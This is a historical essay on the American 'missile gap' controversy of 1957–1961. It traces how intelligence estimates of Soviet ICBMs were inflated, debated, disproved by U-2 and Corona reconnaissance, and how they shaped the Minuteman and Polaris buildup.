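Kaplan's account of what followed, in Bird and Bird, draws on a memorandum by Stoertz and a letter by Symington. Symington asked Dulles for a briefing in late July and found that the CIA's figures differed greatly from Lanphier's. On 6 August he returned with Lanphier, who told Dulles that his own people were misleading him and that the Soviets had tested far more than six ICBMs. Dulles and Stoertz said they had never heard anything like this.

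Dulles gave the question to an interagency committee on guided missiles led by Air Force Colonel Earl McFarland. At a third meeting in mid-August, McFarland reported that the committee had found nothing to support the claim. The Soviets had fired six ICBMs, and four had probably landed in the target area. The committee suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles in their count. The Soviets had fired about a dozen of those by that summer, and an American radar in Turkey could observe both Soviet test ranges. Stoertz told WGBH that he never learned where the claim had come from.

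Lanphier made a better objection when he pointed out a real contradiction in the official position. Six tests by August 1958 were far short of the twenty that Convair thought a missile needed, yet the agencies were forecasting 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1959 or 1960. Either the Soviets had carried out more tests or the forecast was wrong. Lanphier believed there had been more tests, which was the explanation that suited his employer. In fact the forecast was wrong, as Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded over the next several months.

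On 29 August Symington gave Eisenhower a letter saying that the intelligence agencies were wrong and were misleading him. Eisenhower answered that Symington's sources in the Air Force could not know everything that people at the top knew. He did not mention his best evidence against the missile gap, the U-2 flights and the radar in Turkey, which he kept secret from Congress. He also had the bomber gap in mind, which gave him good reason to doubt the new one. That year he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and Goodpaster reported that the forecasts had rested on a series of false assumptions about Soviet factories.

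In 1986 an interviewer told Stoertz that Lanphier had also said the agencies had no committee looking for deployed missiles and were not looking for them at all. Stoertz replied that agencies could search without a committee, and that Dulles had asked him and others about deployment as early as the Suez crisis of 1956. But the charge had some truth in it. Parkinson and Potter write that the CIA's research office did not have even five or six analysts working exclusively on deployment until mid-1959, and the interagency group on deployment dates from February 1960.

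Lanphier resigned from Convair amid allegations that he was trying to drum up business for the company, and campaigned publicly for six months. In WGBH's *Interview with Thomas Lanphier, 1986* (1986), he denied that his motives were political, but acknowledged that Eisenhower had seen him as an example of the military-industrial complex's undue influence. Time called him an "overzealous missilemaker" who seemed to confirm Eisenhower's private suspicions. Stoertz, more generously, thought that people in Lanphier's position knew how much faster they could work with more money, assumed that the Soviets had as much as they wanted, and concluded that the Soviets must be far ahead. On this view, working at Convair would have led Lanphier to much the same belief even without a financial interest.

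### Joseph Alsop and the worst case

Stoertz credited the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop with coining the phrase "missile gap". They had been writing about Soviet missiles since before Sputnik. In 1957 they learned that the government knew of Soviet long-range missile tests, and they asked Dulles whether a story would put an agent's life at risk. According to Joseph Alsop's own interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Dulles said it would not and let them publish, provided they did not explain how the government knew.

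Timothy Naftali, a historian of the Kennedy and Khrushchev years, said at the JFK Library that the Air Force deliberately leaked its estimates and that Alsop and others built their case on them. Newspaper readers therefore got the highest numbers, usually without the dissents. Alsop disliked the word "leak" and said that a reporter who knew a subject and its experts thoroughly could work out the last five per cent himself.

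Alsop defended his columns by arguing that a government should plan for the worst case when national survival is at stake and it can afford to, whether or not the numbers were right. The Gaither panel had heard that 160 working ICBMs would be enough to destroy the American deterrent while its bases were so concentrated. The Soviets were able to build 160, and the U-2 had photographed so little of their territory that nobody could show they had not. Alsop compared studying the Soviet Union from U-2 pictures to working out how Americans live from a visit to Greenwich, Connecticut, a very rich town. He said that relying on a guess about Soviet intentions was playing Russian roulette.

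He had little faith in the CIA analysts who made the estimates, and said they had been wrong about Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the missiles in Cuba. But only the mistake about Hungary could have been a reason to doubt them in 1960, since the other two came later. He also suspected that the Eisenhower administration was pressing them for low estimates to avoid spending money on defence.

The argument is a good reason to take inexpensive precautions. Alsop wanted SAC to keep part of its force in the air at all times, which would have protected it whether or not the Soviets had built the missiles. The argument is a much weaker reason to expect 160 missiles or to tell the public that they were coming. Worst cases also have no natural limit. In 1957, some SAC intelligence officers thought the Soviets might have up to 1,000 ICBMs by the early 1960s, and nobody could disprove that figure either.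 Even the estimate based on intentions, which Alsop attacked as complacent, was at least 35 times too high for mid-1961. He later said, wrongly, that it had turned out "by chance" to be nearly accurate.

Alsop seems to have been sincere. On 25 September 1961, four days after the agencies cut their estimate, he reported the new estimate's main result in *The Washington Post*, including the conclusion that the Soviets had far too few missiles to consider a surprise attack.

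### The Senate hearing of January 1960

The argument over intentions became public when the agencies lowered their forecast. Stoertz told WGBH that administration spokesmen first used the lower numbers to argue that American missile programmes were adequate. When Democratic senators pressed them, the spokesmen explained that the analysts were now estimating Soviet intentions. Alsop wrote that the CIA was trying to read the Russian mind. Symington said that officials had cooked the intelligence books to balance the budget books.

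The suspicion had some basis. Eisenhower wanted to hold down military spending, so his administration also had a stake in the estimate, and its spokesmen had announced the new method together with a conclusion that suited them. Stoertz said the accusation astonished the analysts. They thought they were revising a forecast on better evidence, and he said they had never considered American budgets.

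On 29 January 1960 Dulles appeared before a joint session of two Senate bodies, both chaired by Lyndon Johnson. Parkinson and Potter, whose history is in Bird and Bird, call it the roughest hearing of the controversy. Johnson said the senators wanted to know why the agencies had changed how they measured the threat. Dulles showed them charts of the tests and the projected Soviet force, and said that 15 of the 21 successful long-range firings had taken place in 1959. The committee's lawyer, Edwin Weisl, cross-examined him until after half past five.

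Prados gave a different account at the JFK Library, in which Dulles refused to discuss the estimate, so Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12, and the next day's *New York Times* reported that the head of the CIA had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead. Parkinson and Potter are more reliable here because they cite the transcript page by page, and in it Dulles explains the projections at length. The three-to-one ratio came from McElroy's testimony the year before. Prados's figure of about 35 Soviet missiles was also a forecast for mid-1960, so dividing it by the American force in January would have compared forces at two different dates.

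On 29 January, Dulles told the senators that Air Force Intelligence expected a considerably larger Soviet force, particularly after 1962. From then on, the leading Democratic critics at least knew that the experts disagreed, so Kaplan cannot be right that nobody in the Senate knew about the wide disagreements between the agencies throughout this period.

The hearing was partly political theatre, but it made the agencies check each other's work more thoroughly. Dulles left it angry and ordered his staff and the other agencies to go over the evidence again. The Air Force had used a long list of suspected launch sites in a briefing but had not given it to the interagency missile committee. McFarland, the Air Force colonel who had investigated Lanphier's claim, had to demand the material from his own service. That April the CIA also set up a task force of about 30 analysts.

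### Khrushchev's interest

The Soviet leader had as strong an interest in high estimates of Soviet missile numbers as the US Air Force did. If Americans believed he had many missiles, he could get some of the political benefit of a large force without paying for one. Bird and Bird date the first misleading Soviet statements to January 1957, seven months before the first successful ICBM test.

Naftali, who has worked with records of the Soviet leadership's meetings, said at the JFK Library that Khrushchev bluffed because he was weak. The records show a government that had to choose between weapons and housing and worried about balconies falling off apartment buildings. In late 1959, after a visit to the United States, Khrushchev decided to spend more on consumers, cut conventional forces and rely on strategic missiles that would take years to develop. He needed to hide the weakness in the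 meantime because he feared the Americans would exploit it. That decision came too late to explain the boasts of 1957 and 1958, but the shortage of resources predated it.

Prados added that the Soviets had a spy, the Army officer William Whalen, who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and had access to the National Intelligence Estimates. Khrushchev could have seen which of his claims the Americans believed if Whalen's reports reached him.

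Some of Khrushchev's claims persuaded the analysts. In early 1959 Roland Inlow of the CIA's missile branch asked the agency's specialists in Soviet propaganda to examine Moscow's statements about rockets. That June, Inlow and Edward Proctor accepted as fact that the Soviets had begun to mass-produce ICBMs. A year later, their work did the most to cast doubt on a large deployment. Stoertz admitted to WGBH that Khrushchev's exaggerations had "deceived us somewhat".

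Khrushchev's boasts should have carried little weight, because he could gain by announcing mass production whether he had hundreds of missiles or hardly any. But an American president could not easily dismiss them while Khrushchev was threatening the Western position in Berlin. Naftali asked how a president without good intelligence could safely say that an adversary was bluffing. In 1961 a Soviet colonel told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing.

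### What Kennedy knew

John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 campaign for re-election to the Senate and again when he ran for president. It suited his larger theme that the country had stagnated under Eisenhower. He said "we are losing the satellite missile race" and blamed complacency, budget cuts and mismanagement. At other times he was more careful, saying that he wanted to avoid the conflicting claims about dates and numbers, and that in an age of uncertainty he would rather "err on the side of security".

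Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Kennedy had access to the intelligence before he became president, contrary to a common defence of him. It cites a letter in which Dulles told Eisenhower that he had briefed Kennedy on 23 July 1960 and Johnson, Kennedy's running mate, on 28 July. Each briefing lasted a little over two hours and included an analysis of Soviet missiles and long-range bombers. Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race. Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department, and Kennedy said he hoped to see Defense Secretary Thomas Gates.

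The briefing does not prove that Kennedy knew the gap was false, though some people cite it to accuse him of lying. Day writes that CIA analysts thought there were no more than a dozen Soviet ICBMs, but that was roughly their view of the force already in place, not their forecast. The official estimate in July was still 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, and a week after the briefing the CIA's own figure was about 150. In August 1958 Symington had said the United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles in 1961, which would give the Soviets a lead of 75 to 135 under the official forecast. The American plans may have changed by 1960, but Kennedy could have heard everything the CIA believed and still concluded that a gap was coming.

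Stoertz noted in his talking paper for the CIA that the forecast was substantially unchanged at the time of the election. Day concludes that Kennedy could legitimately take the Air Force's side as long as the uncertainty lasted. It is harder to defend Kennedy for speaking as if the matter were settled. Day suggests that historians compare Kennedy's speeches from before and after 23 July to see whether he toned down his claims, which would be a better test of his honesty than the briefing alone.

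Kennedy later joked about his part in promoting the missile gap. In a conversation he secretly taped in the White House, his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, blamed the gap on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon. Kennedy said he was one of those who had "put that myth around", and called himself patriotic and misguided. In the spring of 1963 he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a study of how the myth had arisen.

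### Whether the estimates caused the alarm

Stoertz argued in the CIA talking paper that the estimates of 1957 to 1960 "contributed to" the missile gap crisis "but they did not cause it". He attributed the crisis partly to the impression that the Soviet missile tests and space flights of 1957 made on everybody, including the estimators. He also blamed the public comparison of estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones, which the agencies had not made.

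Stoertz had helped write the estimates, so he too had an interest in this conclusion. The order of events partly supports him. The Alsops published their first stories before Sputnik, and the Gaither panel reported a month before the agencies' largest overestimate, in December 1957. Americans would have been alarmed that autumn regardless of what the CIA had written.

But nobody could tell from Sputnik how many missiles the Soviets would have in 1961. Symington, the RAND analysts and Alsop all took their numbers from the intelligence agencies, directly or through the Air Force, and for two years the agencies had no lower figure to give them. If the agencies had said openly in the December 1957 estimate that nobody knew how many ICBMs the Soviets would build, the Air Force would still have asked for more missiles, but it would have had to defend its forecast without the CIA's agreement.

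## How reconnaissance disproved the estimates

To correct the forecasts, American intelligence had to establish that hundreds of Soviet launchers did not exist. Bird and Bird point out that few people saw the problem this way at the time. Analysts were trying to find missile sites, but finding one or two could not show that there were no others. To show that, they needed photographs of most of the places where the Soviets could have put launch sites.

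### The limits of the U-2

The U-2 worked best when the Americans already knew where to send it. On 5 August 1957, a U-2 following a railway line through Kazakhstan photographed the Tyuratam test range from a distance. Just over three weeks later, after the Soviets had announced their first successful ICBM test, another U-2 flew directly over the range. But each flight covered only a strip of a huge country, and the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, counts only 23 successful flights over Soviet territory by the end of April 1960. Those flights missed most of the areas where the Soviets might have deployed ICBMs.

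Eisenhower had political reasons to limit U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. Every flight violated Soviet airspace, the Soviets protested vigorously, and he hoped to negotiate some form of arms control. He stopped the flights for sixteen months and allowed them again only in the summer of 1959. According to *The U-2 and the "Missile-Gap" Debate*, a chapter of the CIA's history of the aircraft, he changed his mind mainly because of the growing controversy over the gap.

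On 1 May 1960 a Soviet anti-aircraft missile brought down Francis Gary Powers's U-2. His main targets were Tyuratam, the northern port of Severodvinsk, and two suspected ICBM complexes at Plesetsk and Yurya. The CIA historians Parkinson and Potter, in Bird and Bird, believe that his photographs would have shown launch facilities at both complexes. They might also have shown that Yurya was for a new type of missile, which would have undermined the forecasts more than a year before the agencies dropped them. Instead, the Soviets captured Powers and the flights over their country ended.

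The area to search was also growing. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, the CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of June 1961, explains why. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, originally had a range of about 5,000 nautical miles, so the Soviets had to put it in the north-west or the Far East to reach most of the United States. By about mid-1960 they had made the nose cone lighter and extended the range to 7,000 nautical miles, which let the missile reach any American target from almost anywhere in the Soviet Union. The Americans therefore needed to search the whole country at about the time they lost the use of their reconnaissance aircraft.

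### What Corona could see

Eisenhower had approved the CIA's plan in February 1958 for a satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union from orbit and send the film back to Earth in a capsule. The first twelve missions failed because of faults in the rocket, the satellite or the recovery system, according to *CORONA*, a history from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The thirteenth succeeded but carried no film. The fourteenth went up on 18 August 1960, and the Americans recovered its capsule the next day with 3,000 feet of film. The film covered 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, about a fifth of the country, and provided more usable photography than all the U-2 flights together.

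The pictures were much less detailed than the U-2's, but they showed whole regions, which was more useful for this search than a sharp view of a small area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* puts the early resolution at 35 to 40 feet, so nothing much smaller than a bus would show up. An SS-6 site was much larger than that. The missile weighed close to 500,000 pounds and travelled by rail, so every site needed a railway spur, and the agencies thought that a complex with several pairs of launchers might spread over many square miles. Analysts also knew what to look for, because the installations at Tyuratam closely resembled the sites in the field.

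Corona settled the matter gradually. The August photographs showed no direct evidence of ICBM deployment, and in October Edward Proctor, who led the CIA's missile task force, still could not foresee a major breakthrough. The next successful mission, on 10 December, photographed Plesetsk. Proctor's group wrote a study of the installation there, but the agencies did not firmly identify it as an SS-6 complex until 1962. Progress sped up in the summer of 1961, when better photographs from June and July revealed two ICBM complexes. Other photographs showed that many suspected areas contained none.

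### A new missile and a Soviet colonel

The missing launchers were still unexplained. Because the Soviets kept testing the SS-6, the estimators had assumed they would deploy it widely. Two other sources of information weakened this assumption.

On 25 October 1960, Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. American analysts already suspected something odd had happened at the Tyuratam missile range. They later found that an unusual number of aircraft had flown there from Moscow and Dnepropetrovsk, beginning on the day of the broadcast, and that the range had then stopped work for three months. Over the following months, secret sources reported that an explosion had killed or injured hundreds of people. Proctor's task force concluded that a new kind of ICBM had blown up during its first launch.

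The new missile, the SS-7, was smaller than the SS-6 and used liquid fuel that could stay in its tanks, so it needed far fewer support facilities. The SS-6 was about twice the size of the American Atlas, and the Soviets could not easily protect it in hardened sites. If a better missile was nearly ready, they had good reason to wait for it.

Parkinson and Potter write that data from launches in February and March 1961 confirmed the arrival of the SS-7. The agencies were less sure at the time. In June they noted that Soviet tests had suddenly become much less reliable. They suggested that the Soviets were trying out redesigned parts or training inexperienced crews. They also said that some of the launches might be the first of a new missile, but they did not expect one to be operational until about 1963.

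The other source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, who made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. In a report the CIA issued on 16 May 1961, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted people to think he had an enormous ICBM programme when it hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, because they could direct their whole economy towards building them. Before the Soviets arrested him in late 1962, he supplied about 5,000 pages of Russian documents, including a secret bulletin that showed how the missile forces were organised.

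The agencies had started to lower their figures before Penkovsky's report appeared, although he is sometimes credited with showing that the gap did not exist. The CIA cut its estimate for mid-1961 from 150 launchers to between 50 and 100 in the *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* of 8 May. A month later, after receiving his report, the agencies adopted the same range. Their caution made sense, since a single agent can be misinformed or working for the other side. His report became more valuable as the photographs and missile tests began to agree with it. It also made Roland Inlow, Proctor's deputy, realise how little evidence of Soviet deployment three years of urgent searching had produced.

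### What an empty photograph proves

Finding no ICBM sites in part of a search area can be strong evidence that there are few in the whole area. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites have photographed half of the area where sites might be, that analysts would recognise any site in the pictures, and that the Soviets chose each location independently of the others. Each site then has a one-in-two chance of lying outside the photographs. If there are ten sites, the chance of missing all of them is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 per cent.

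A search that photographs half the area has a 50 per cent chance of missing a single site and about a 0.1 per cent chance of missing all ten if there are ten. Finding nothing is therefore about 500 times as likely with one site as with ten. If the search photographed only a tenth of the area, the chance of missing all ten would rise to about 35 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

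- **Clustered sites.** If the ten sites stand in two groups of five, and each group is either wholly inside or wholly outside the photographs, the chance of missing everything rises from 0.1 per cent to 25 per cent.
- **Hidden sites.** If analysts recognise only half the sites that they photograph, because of trees, cloud or unfinished construction, the chance of missing all ten independent sites is about 5.6 per cent.
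- **Sites placed to avoid the camera.** If the Soviets know which areas the Americans can photograph and build elsewhere, finding nothing proves very little about the rest of the country.

The Air Force relied on arguments of this kind in June 1961. Its intelligence chief thought the Soviets would probably build several complexes close together so that they could share supplies and specialised maintenance. He believed there was reasonably good evidence of deployment in at least six areas, with 10 to 15 complexes in total. He also argued that Soviet secrecy was so strict, and American coverage so incomplete, that nobody could expect to identify more than a small part of the programme.

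Clustering alone could not have hidden a programme of that size for long. If there were six independent groups and satellites had photographed half the area, the chance of missing them all would be 1 in 64. The argument from secrecy was harder to answer, but it weakened as the satellites covered more ground. The Air Force also suspected about 20 other areas, and its intelligence chief wrote that if some turned out to be mistakes, others would "undoubtedly" replace them. By that reasoning, no amount of photography could lower the estimate.

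The shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe gave the agencies a way to check whether the Soviets could hide missiles on a large scale. By September 1961 the agencies had firmly identified about 50 fixed sites for these missiles, with some 200 launch pads, in the western Soviet Union. These sites were also in wooded areas, and the agencies had previously thought that the missiles belonged to mobile units. Because American intelligence could find these pads, its failure to find many ICBM pads was stronger evidence that few existed.

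The National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961 listed five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes: Yurya, Plesetsk, Verkhnyaya Salda, Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma. The agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where deployment was most likely, so simple scaling would suggest no more than about ten complexes in all, most of them unfinished. Nobody had suspected Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma, so the Air Force was right that the Soviets could build where the Americans did not expect them. But this was a reason to allow for only a few more sites, and the agencies did so.

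### The two estimates of 1961

On 7 June 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 operational ICBM launchers. On 21 September they lowered the estimate to 10 to 25, with only one dissent.

| Agency | Launchers in 1961: June estimate | Launchers in 1961: September estimate | Launchers in mid-1963: June estimate | Launchers in mid-1963: September estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50–100 | 10–25 | 150–300 | 75–125 |
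| State Department | 75–125 | Agreed with majority | 200–450 | Agreed with majority |
| Army and Navy | "A few" | Agreed with majority | 100–200 | Agreed with majority |
| Air Force | At least 120 | About 50 | About 550 | About 250 |

The June figure of 50 to 100 launchers went well beyond the evidence. The agencies could not confirm the location of a single launcher outside the test range. They wrote that reasonably good evidence supported two to four complexes, each probably with four or six launchers, or 8 to 24 launchers in total. They reached the higher figure by assuming 10 to 15 complexes, and said that this rested mainly on their sense of the programme's pace and their judgment of how much they had probably missed. The range of 8 to 24 is close to the September estimate, but partly by luck, because the agencies had counted Polyarnyy Ural, where the Soviets had abandoned construction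 in 1959.

The agencies admitted in June that they could not choose between two explanations for the lack of confirmed sites. Either their coverage was too limited and Soviet security too good, or the Soviets had built very little. The Army and Navy chose the second. They argued that a missile as unwieldy as the SS-6 needed so much construction that the Americans would have noticed a substantial programme. They also pointed out that in other missile programmes the Soviets had built a trial launch site at the test range before, or at the same time as, the first operational site. No trial site for the ICBM had appeared until 1960. This reasoning was better than the majority's because it used knowledge of Soviet practice to work out what the analysts should have seen.

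Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviets could possibly have as well as the probable one. He put the maximum at 200 launchers and said 100 was more likely. His figures were too high, but the distinction was sensible, since officials had often treated a possible Soviet force as the expected one.

Before the September estimate, Allen Dulles's panel of missile experts met again under Laurence Hyland and concluded that the Soviets might have as many as 50 launch pads in use or under construction, but no more than 25 in operation, and that these were too few for a first strike. In September the agencies attributed the low number to a Soviet decision in about 1958 not to deploy many SS-6s. They expected the number of launchers to stay low until the new missile was ready, probably in the second half of 1962.

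The Air Force cut its figure by more than half but still estimated about 50 launchers. Its intelligence chief considered this force a serious threat to American nuclear forces. He argued that the SS-6 had been available early and had performed well in tests, so the Soviets must have deployed it in "substantial" numbers and would keep doing so until its replacement arrived. The majority had made the same argument in 1960, but evidence of the SS-6's drawbacks had since greatly weakened it. The later count for mid-1963 was 91 launchers, within the majority's new range and far below the Air Force's estimate of 250.

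The September 1961 estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet ICBM launchers because the agencies were still unsure of the number. The low end allowed for a few launchers at Tyuratam and at one complex, perhaps Plesetsk, and the high end for other complexes that they had not found. Many accounts say that satellites showed exactly four ICBMs that month, but Parkinson and Potter take that number from an analysis of the whole Soviet programme later in the 1960s. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, made it better known in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). The later count also leaves out the test range, where the agencies had counted at least four launch facilities in June. Adding those to the four launchers in the field gives at least eight, which is close to the low end of the September range.

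### How the public found out

Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, made the first public correction in early February 1961, seven months before the evidence was good enough to support it. He was speaking to reporters at a background briefing, so they were not supposed to name him. According to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, he remarked casually that the Soviets probably had no more ICBMs than the United States at that moment. He did not rule out a Soviet lead in the next three years. The next day's newspapers reported that the missile gap no longer existed, although nearly all the argument had been about a future gap.

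The White House was embarrassed, because Kennedy had campaigned on the gap. His press secretary, Pierre Salinger, called the stories "absolutely wrong". On 8 February, Kennedy told reporters that the Defense Department had not finished its studies and that it would be "premature" to judge whether there was a gap (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1961). He also spoke of McNamara's briefing as if unsure it had taken place.

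In *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, the journalist Richard Reeves says that Kennedy was lying and knew there was no gap. In his version, McNamara told the reporters that any gap was heavily in America's favour. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, partly supported this account in 1986, when he told WGBH that he and McNamara had concluded by February or March that the United States was ahead. But he was recalling a comparison of all nuclear forces, including their total explosive power and reliability, and the United States could have been ahead in that comparison even if the Soviets led in ICBMs. On 14 February, six days after Kennedy's news conference, Sherman Kent wrote in his note for the CIA that the agencies did not know precisely how many ICBMs the Soviets had, or how many they would have by 1963. Kennedy was evasive about the briefing, but he had good reason to say that the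 question was still open.

The public learned of the September estimate through a leak, as it had with the earlier, much higher estimates. On 25 September Joseph Alsop reported in *The Washington Post* that the highest official estimate of current Soviet strength had fallen from about 200 ICBMs to "well under 50", and his readers had no way to check either figure.

The government made its own announcement on 21 October, when Gilpatric spoke to a group of business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. In the long excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much destructive power as the Soviets could use in striking first. The excerpts contain no count of Soviet missiles and no mention of satellites, but he did hint at how he knew. *Kennedy spokesman*, Realtime 1960s' retelling of the day's news, has him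 saying that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

Gilpatric also had political reasons for saying this. The speech came during a crisis over Western access to Berlin, and he told WGBH that the administration wanted to convince the Soviets that it was ready to meet any threat there. It also hoped to persuade its European allies to strengthen their conventional forces. Kennedy read the speech beforehand, his national security adviser drafted parts of it, and the Secretary of State made changes. So the public again heard about the missile balance from people with political reasons to persuade them, though this time those people had much better evidence. Gilpatric also said in the speech that the United States was speeding up deliveries of Polaris submarines and expanding its capacity to produce Minuteman, a new land-based ICBM.

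## What the gap did to the American missile force

By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines. American officials planned much of this force while they believed in the missile gap. But they had begun building ICBMs before Sputnik, and they kept ordering more after September 1961, when they knew the Soviet Union had very few, so the false estimates can explain only part of the buildup.

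### Ten years of plans

| Missile | Plan in January 1958 | Eisenhower's last plan, January 1961 | Kennedy's plan, March 1961 | McNamara's plan for mid-1967, September 1961 | In service in 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 130, including Titan | 135 | 135 | 117 | 0 |
| Titan | Included above | 126 | 108 | 114 | 54 |
| Minuteman | 0 | 540 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Polaris | 48 | 304 | 464 | 656 | 656 |

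The Polaris figures are based on 16 missiles per submarine, and the January 1961 Titan figure is based on nine per squadron. McNamara's plan lists slightly more Titans than Kennedy's, but McNamara recommended buying no more of them.

Eisenhower's last plan included 844 (51 per cent) of the 1,656 Minuteman and Polaris missiles in service in 1967. Kennedy added 220 in March 1961. He and Johnson approved the other 592, more than a third of the total, after the agencies had cut their estimate. Eisenhower might have ordered some of these too, since his goal for Minuteman covered only the period to mid-1964 and he had authorised early purchases for five more submarines.

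### Eisenhower waits for a better missile

The armed services were already developing Atlas, Titan and Polaris when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In November 1957 the Gaither panel asked Eisenhower to raise the planned number of operational ICBMs from 80 to 600. Two months later Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told the National Security Council that the Pentagon planned to produce 130 by mid-1963, according to minutes published by ICAAD, a human rights group. The Council went on to consider ordering more than 130 ICBMs and more than three Polaris submarines, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 363d Meeting of the National Security Council*.

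The Air Force memorandum *ICBM Force Objectives* (February 1958) listed the panel's recommendation of 600 missiles first among the factors behind the service's own goals. The panel had relied on intelligence estimates that the Air Force had helped to write, so its recommendation was not independent support for those goals.

Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. One was Minuteman, which the Air Force began to develop in 1958. Some of this would have happened even if the agencies had forecast Soviet deployment perfectly, because the Soviets had tested an ICBM first.

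Eisenhower never adopted the panel's goal of 600 ICBMs by mid-1963. But by January 1961 he was planning for about 800, with the Minutemen due by mid-1964, so he was set to pass the panel's figure only a year after its deadline. His restraint was largely a decision to wait for a better missile. Time described the policy as keeping a small force of Atlases and Titans until the Air Force could put Minuteman into hundreds of silos around 1964. Khrushchev had made a similar choice with the SS-6.

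On 5 January 1961 Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the planned force would certainly be able to destroy the Soviet Union if the Soviets attacked. His Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, said he had never worried about the situation after 1963, according to the National Security Archive's *Discussion at the 473rd Meeting of the National Security Council* (1961).

### Kennedy's increases of early 1961

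Kennedy enlarged the programme twice in his first ten weeks. In his State of the Union message he ordered "prompt action to accelerate our entire missile program". Three days later McNamara announced that he would speed up Polaris by nine or ten months, as the U.S. Naval Institute (1961) reported.

The larger increase came on 28 March, in Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961). He asked for ten more Polaris submarines, for a total of 29, and for enough factory capacity to build Minutemen twice as fast. He also replaced three squadrons of Minutemen that would have travelled by rail with three larger squadrons in silos, which raised the number of missiles from 540 to 600. The Polaris increase would cost $1.34 billion over four years and the Minuteman changes $96 million. Kennedy also cut the last two planned Titan squadrons, an Air Force witness told Congress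 in *Missile Hearings 16 MAY 1961* (1961).

The agencies had not yet lowered their forecasts, and Kennedy still wrote as though the country was behind. He reminded Congress that officials had acknowledged for years that the United States did not lead the world in missiles. But his argument for the new submarines did not depend on that. Like Albert Wohlstetter, he focused on the force that would survive a first strike, and he called Polaris virtually immune to missile attack. McNamara had preferred Polaris to extra Minutemen for this reason, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. Kennedy defended the extra Minuteman capacity as insurance the country might never need. The gap probably affected how fast he wanted missiles more than which ones he chose.

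### How McNamara reached 1,000

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 900 Minutemen in silos and 100 on trains by mid-1967, along with the 656 Polaris missiles. The White House received the draft shortly after 23 September 1961, within days of the new intelligence estimate.

McNamara's analysts started from a list of Soviet targets that a military study group had drawn up in June. For 1965, the list had 1,200 to 1,700 aiming points, including 200 in cities and 150 bomber bases. The analysts assumed that the Soviets would attack first, with little warning. They made optimistic, middling and pessimistic estimates of how many American weapons would survive, work properly and get past Soviet defences, then calculated what share of each type of target those weapons would destroy.

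The old forecasts still influenced the result. The list allowed for 200 to 500 hardened Soviet missile sites in 1965 and 400 to 1,100 in 1967, although McNamara had no evidence that the Soviets were hardening any. He put current Soviet strength at 25 to 50 launchers, at least twice the agencies' new figure of 10 to 25. He assured Kennedy that even if the Air Force's forecast for mid-1964 came true, each side would have about 850 ICBMs. He was planning an American force of 849 for that date. He clearly wanted a force large enough if the forecast was right, though the match does not prove that he sized the force to the forecast.

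The Air Force wanted a far larger force of 2,300 Minutemen in silos and 300 on trains by mid-1967. The Navy wanted 720 Polaris missiles. McNamara calculated that the missiles the two services requested would cost about $10 billion more than his plan over five years but destroy few extra targets.

McNamara was right about cities, since on middling assumptions his force and the services' force would each destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in Soviet cities in 1967. His own figures for military targets were less favourable to him, because on pessimistic assumptions his force would destroy 43 per cent of the unprotected Soviet ICBM sites and the services' force would destroy 97 per cent. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, had seen an earlier version of the recommendations. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, LeMay (1961) objected that McNamara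 claimed to reject a minimal deterrent but largely recommended one.

McNamara's analysis gave him a reason not to build 2,600 Minutemen, but it did not show that he needed 1,000 rather than 600. He compared his own force with the services' force and did not test one smaller than his own. His plan also went past 1,000, to 1,100 missiles in silos by mid-1969, and he later projected 1,300 and then 1,200 before stopping at 1,000.

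### What the White House advisers thought enough

On 13 November 1961, Kennedy's advisers told him that they found McNamara's argument against a larger force convincing, but most of them thought even the force he proposed was bigger than military needs could justify. Their paper, *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, gave the views of Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, and of the Secretary of State, the national security adviser, the science adviser and others. The advisers pointed out that McNamara's analysis suggested a smaller force would be enough, particularly given the latest intelligence. For example, they asked why he needed 41 submarines to threaten 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already approved could threaten about 150.

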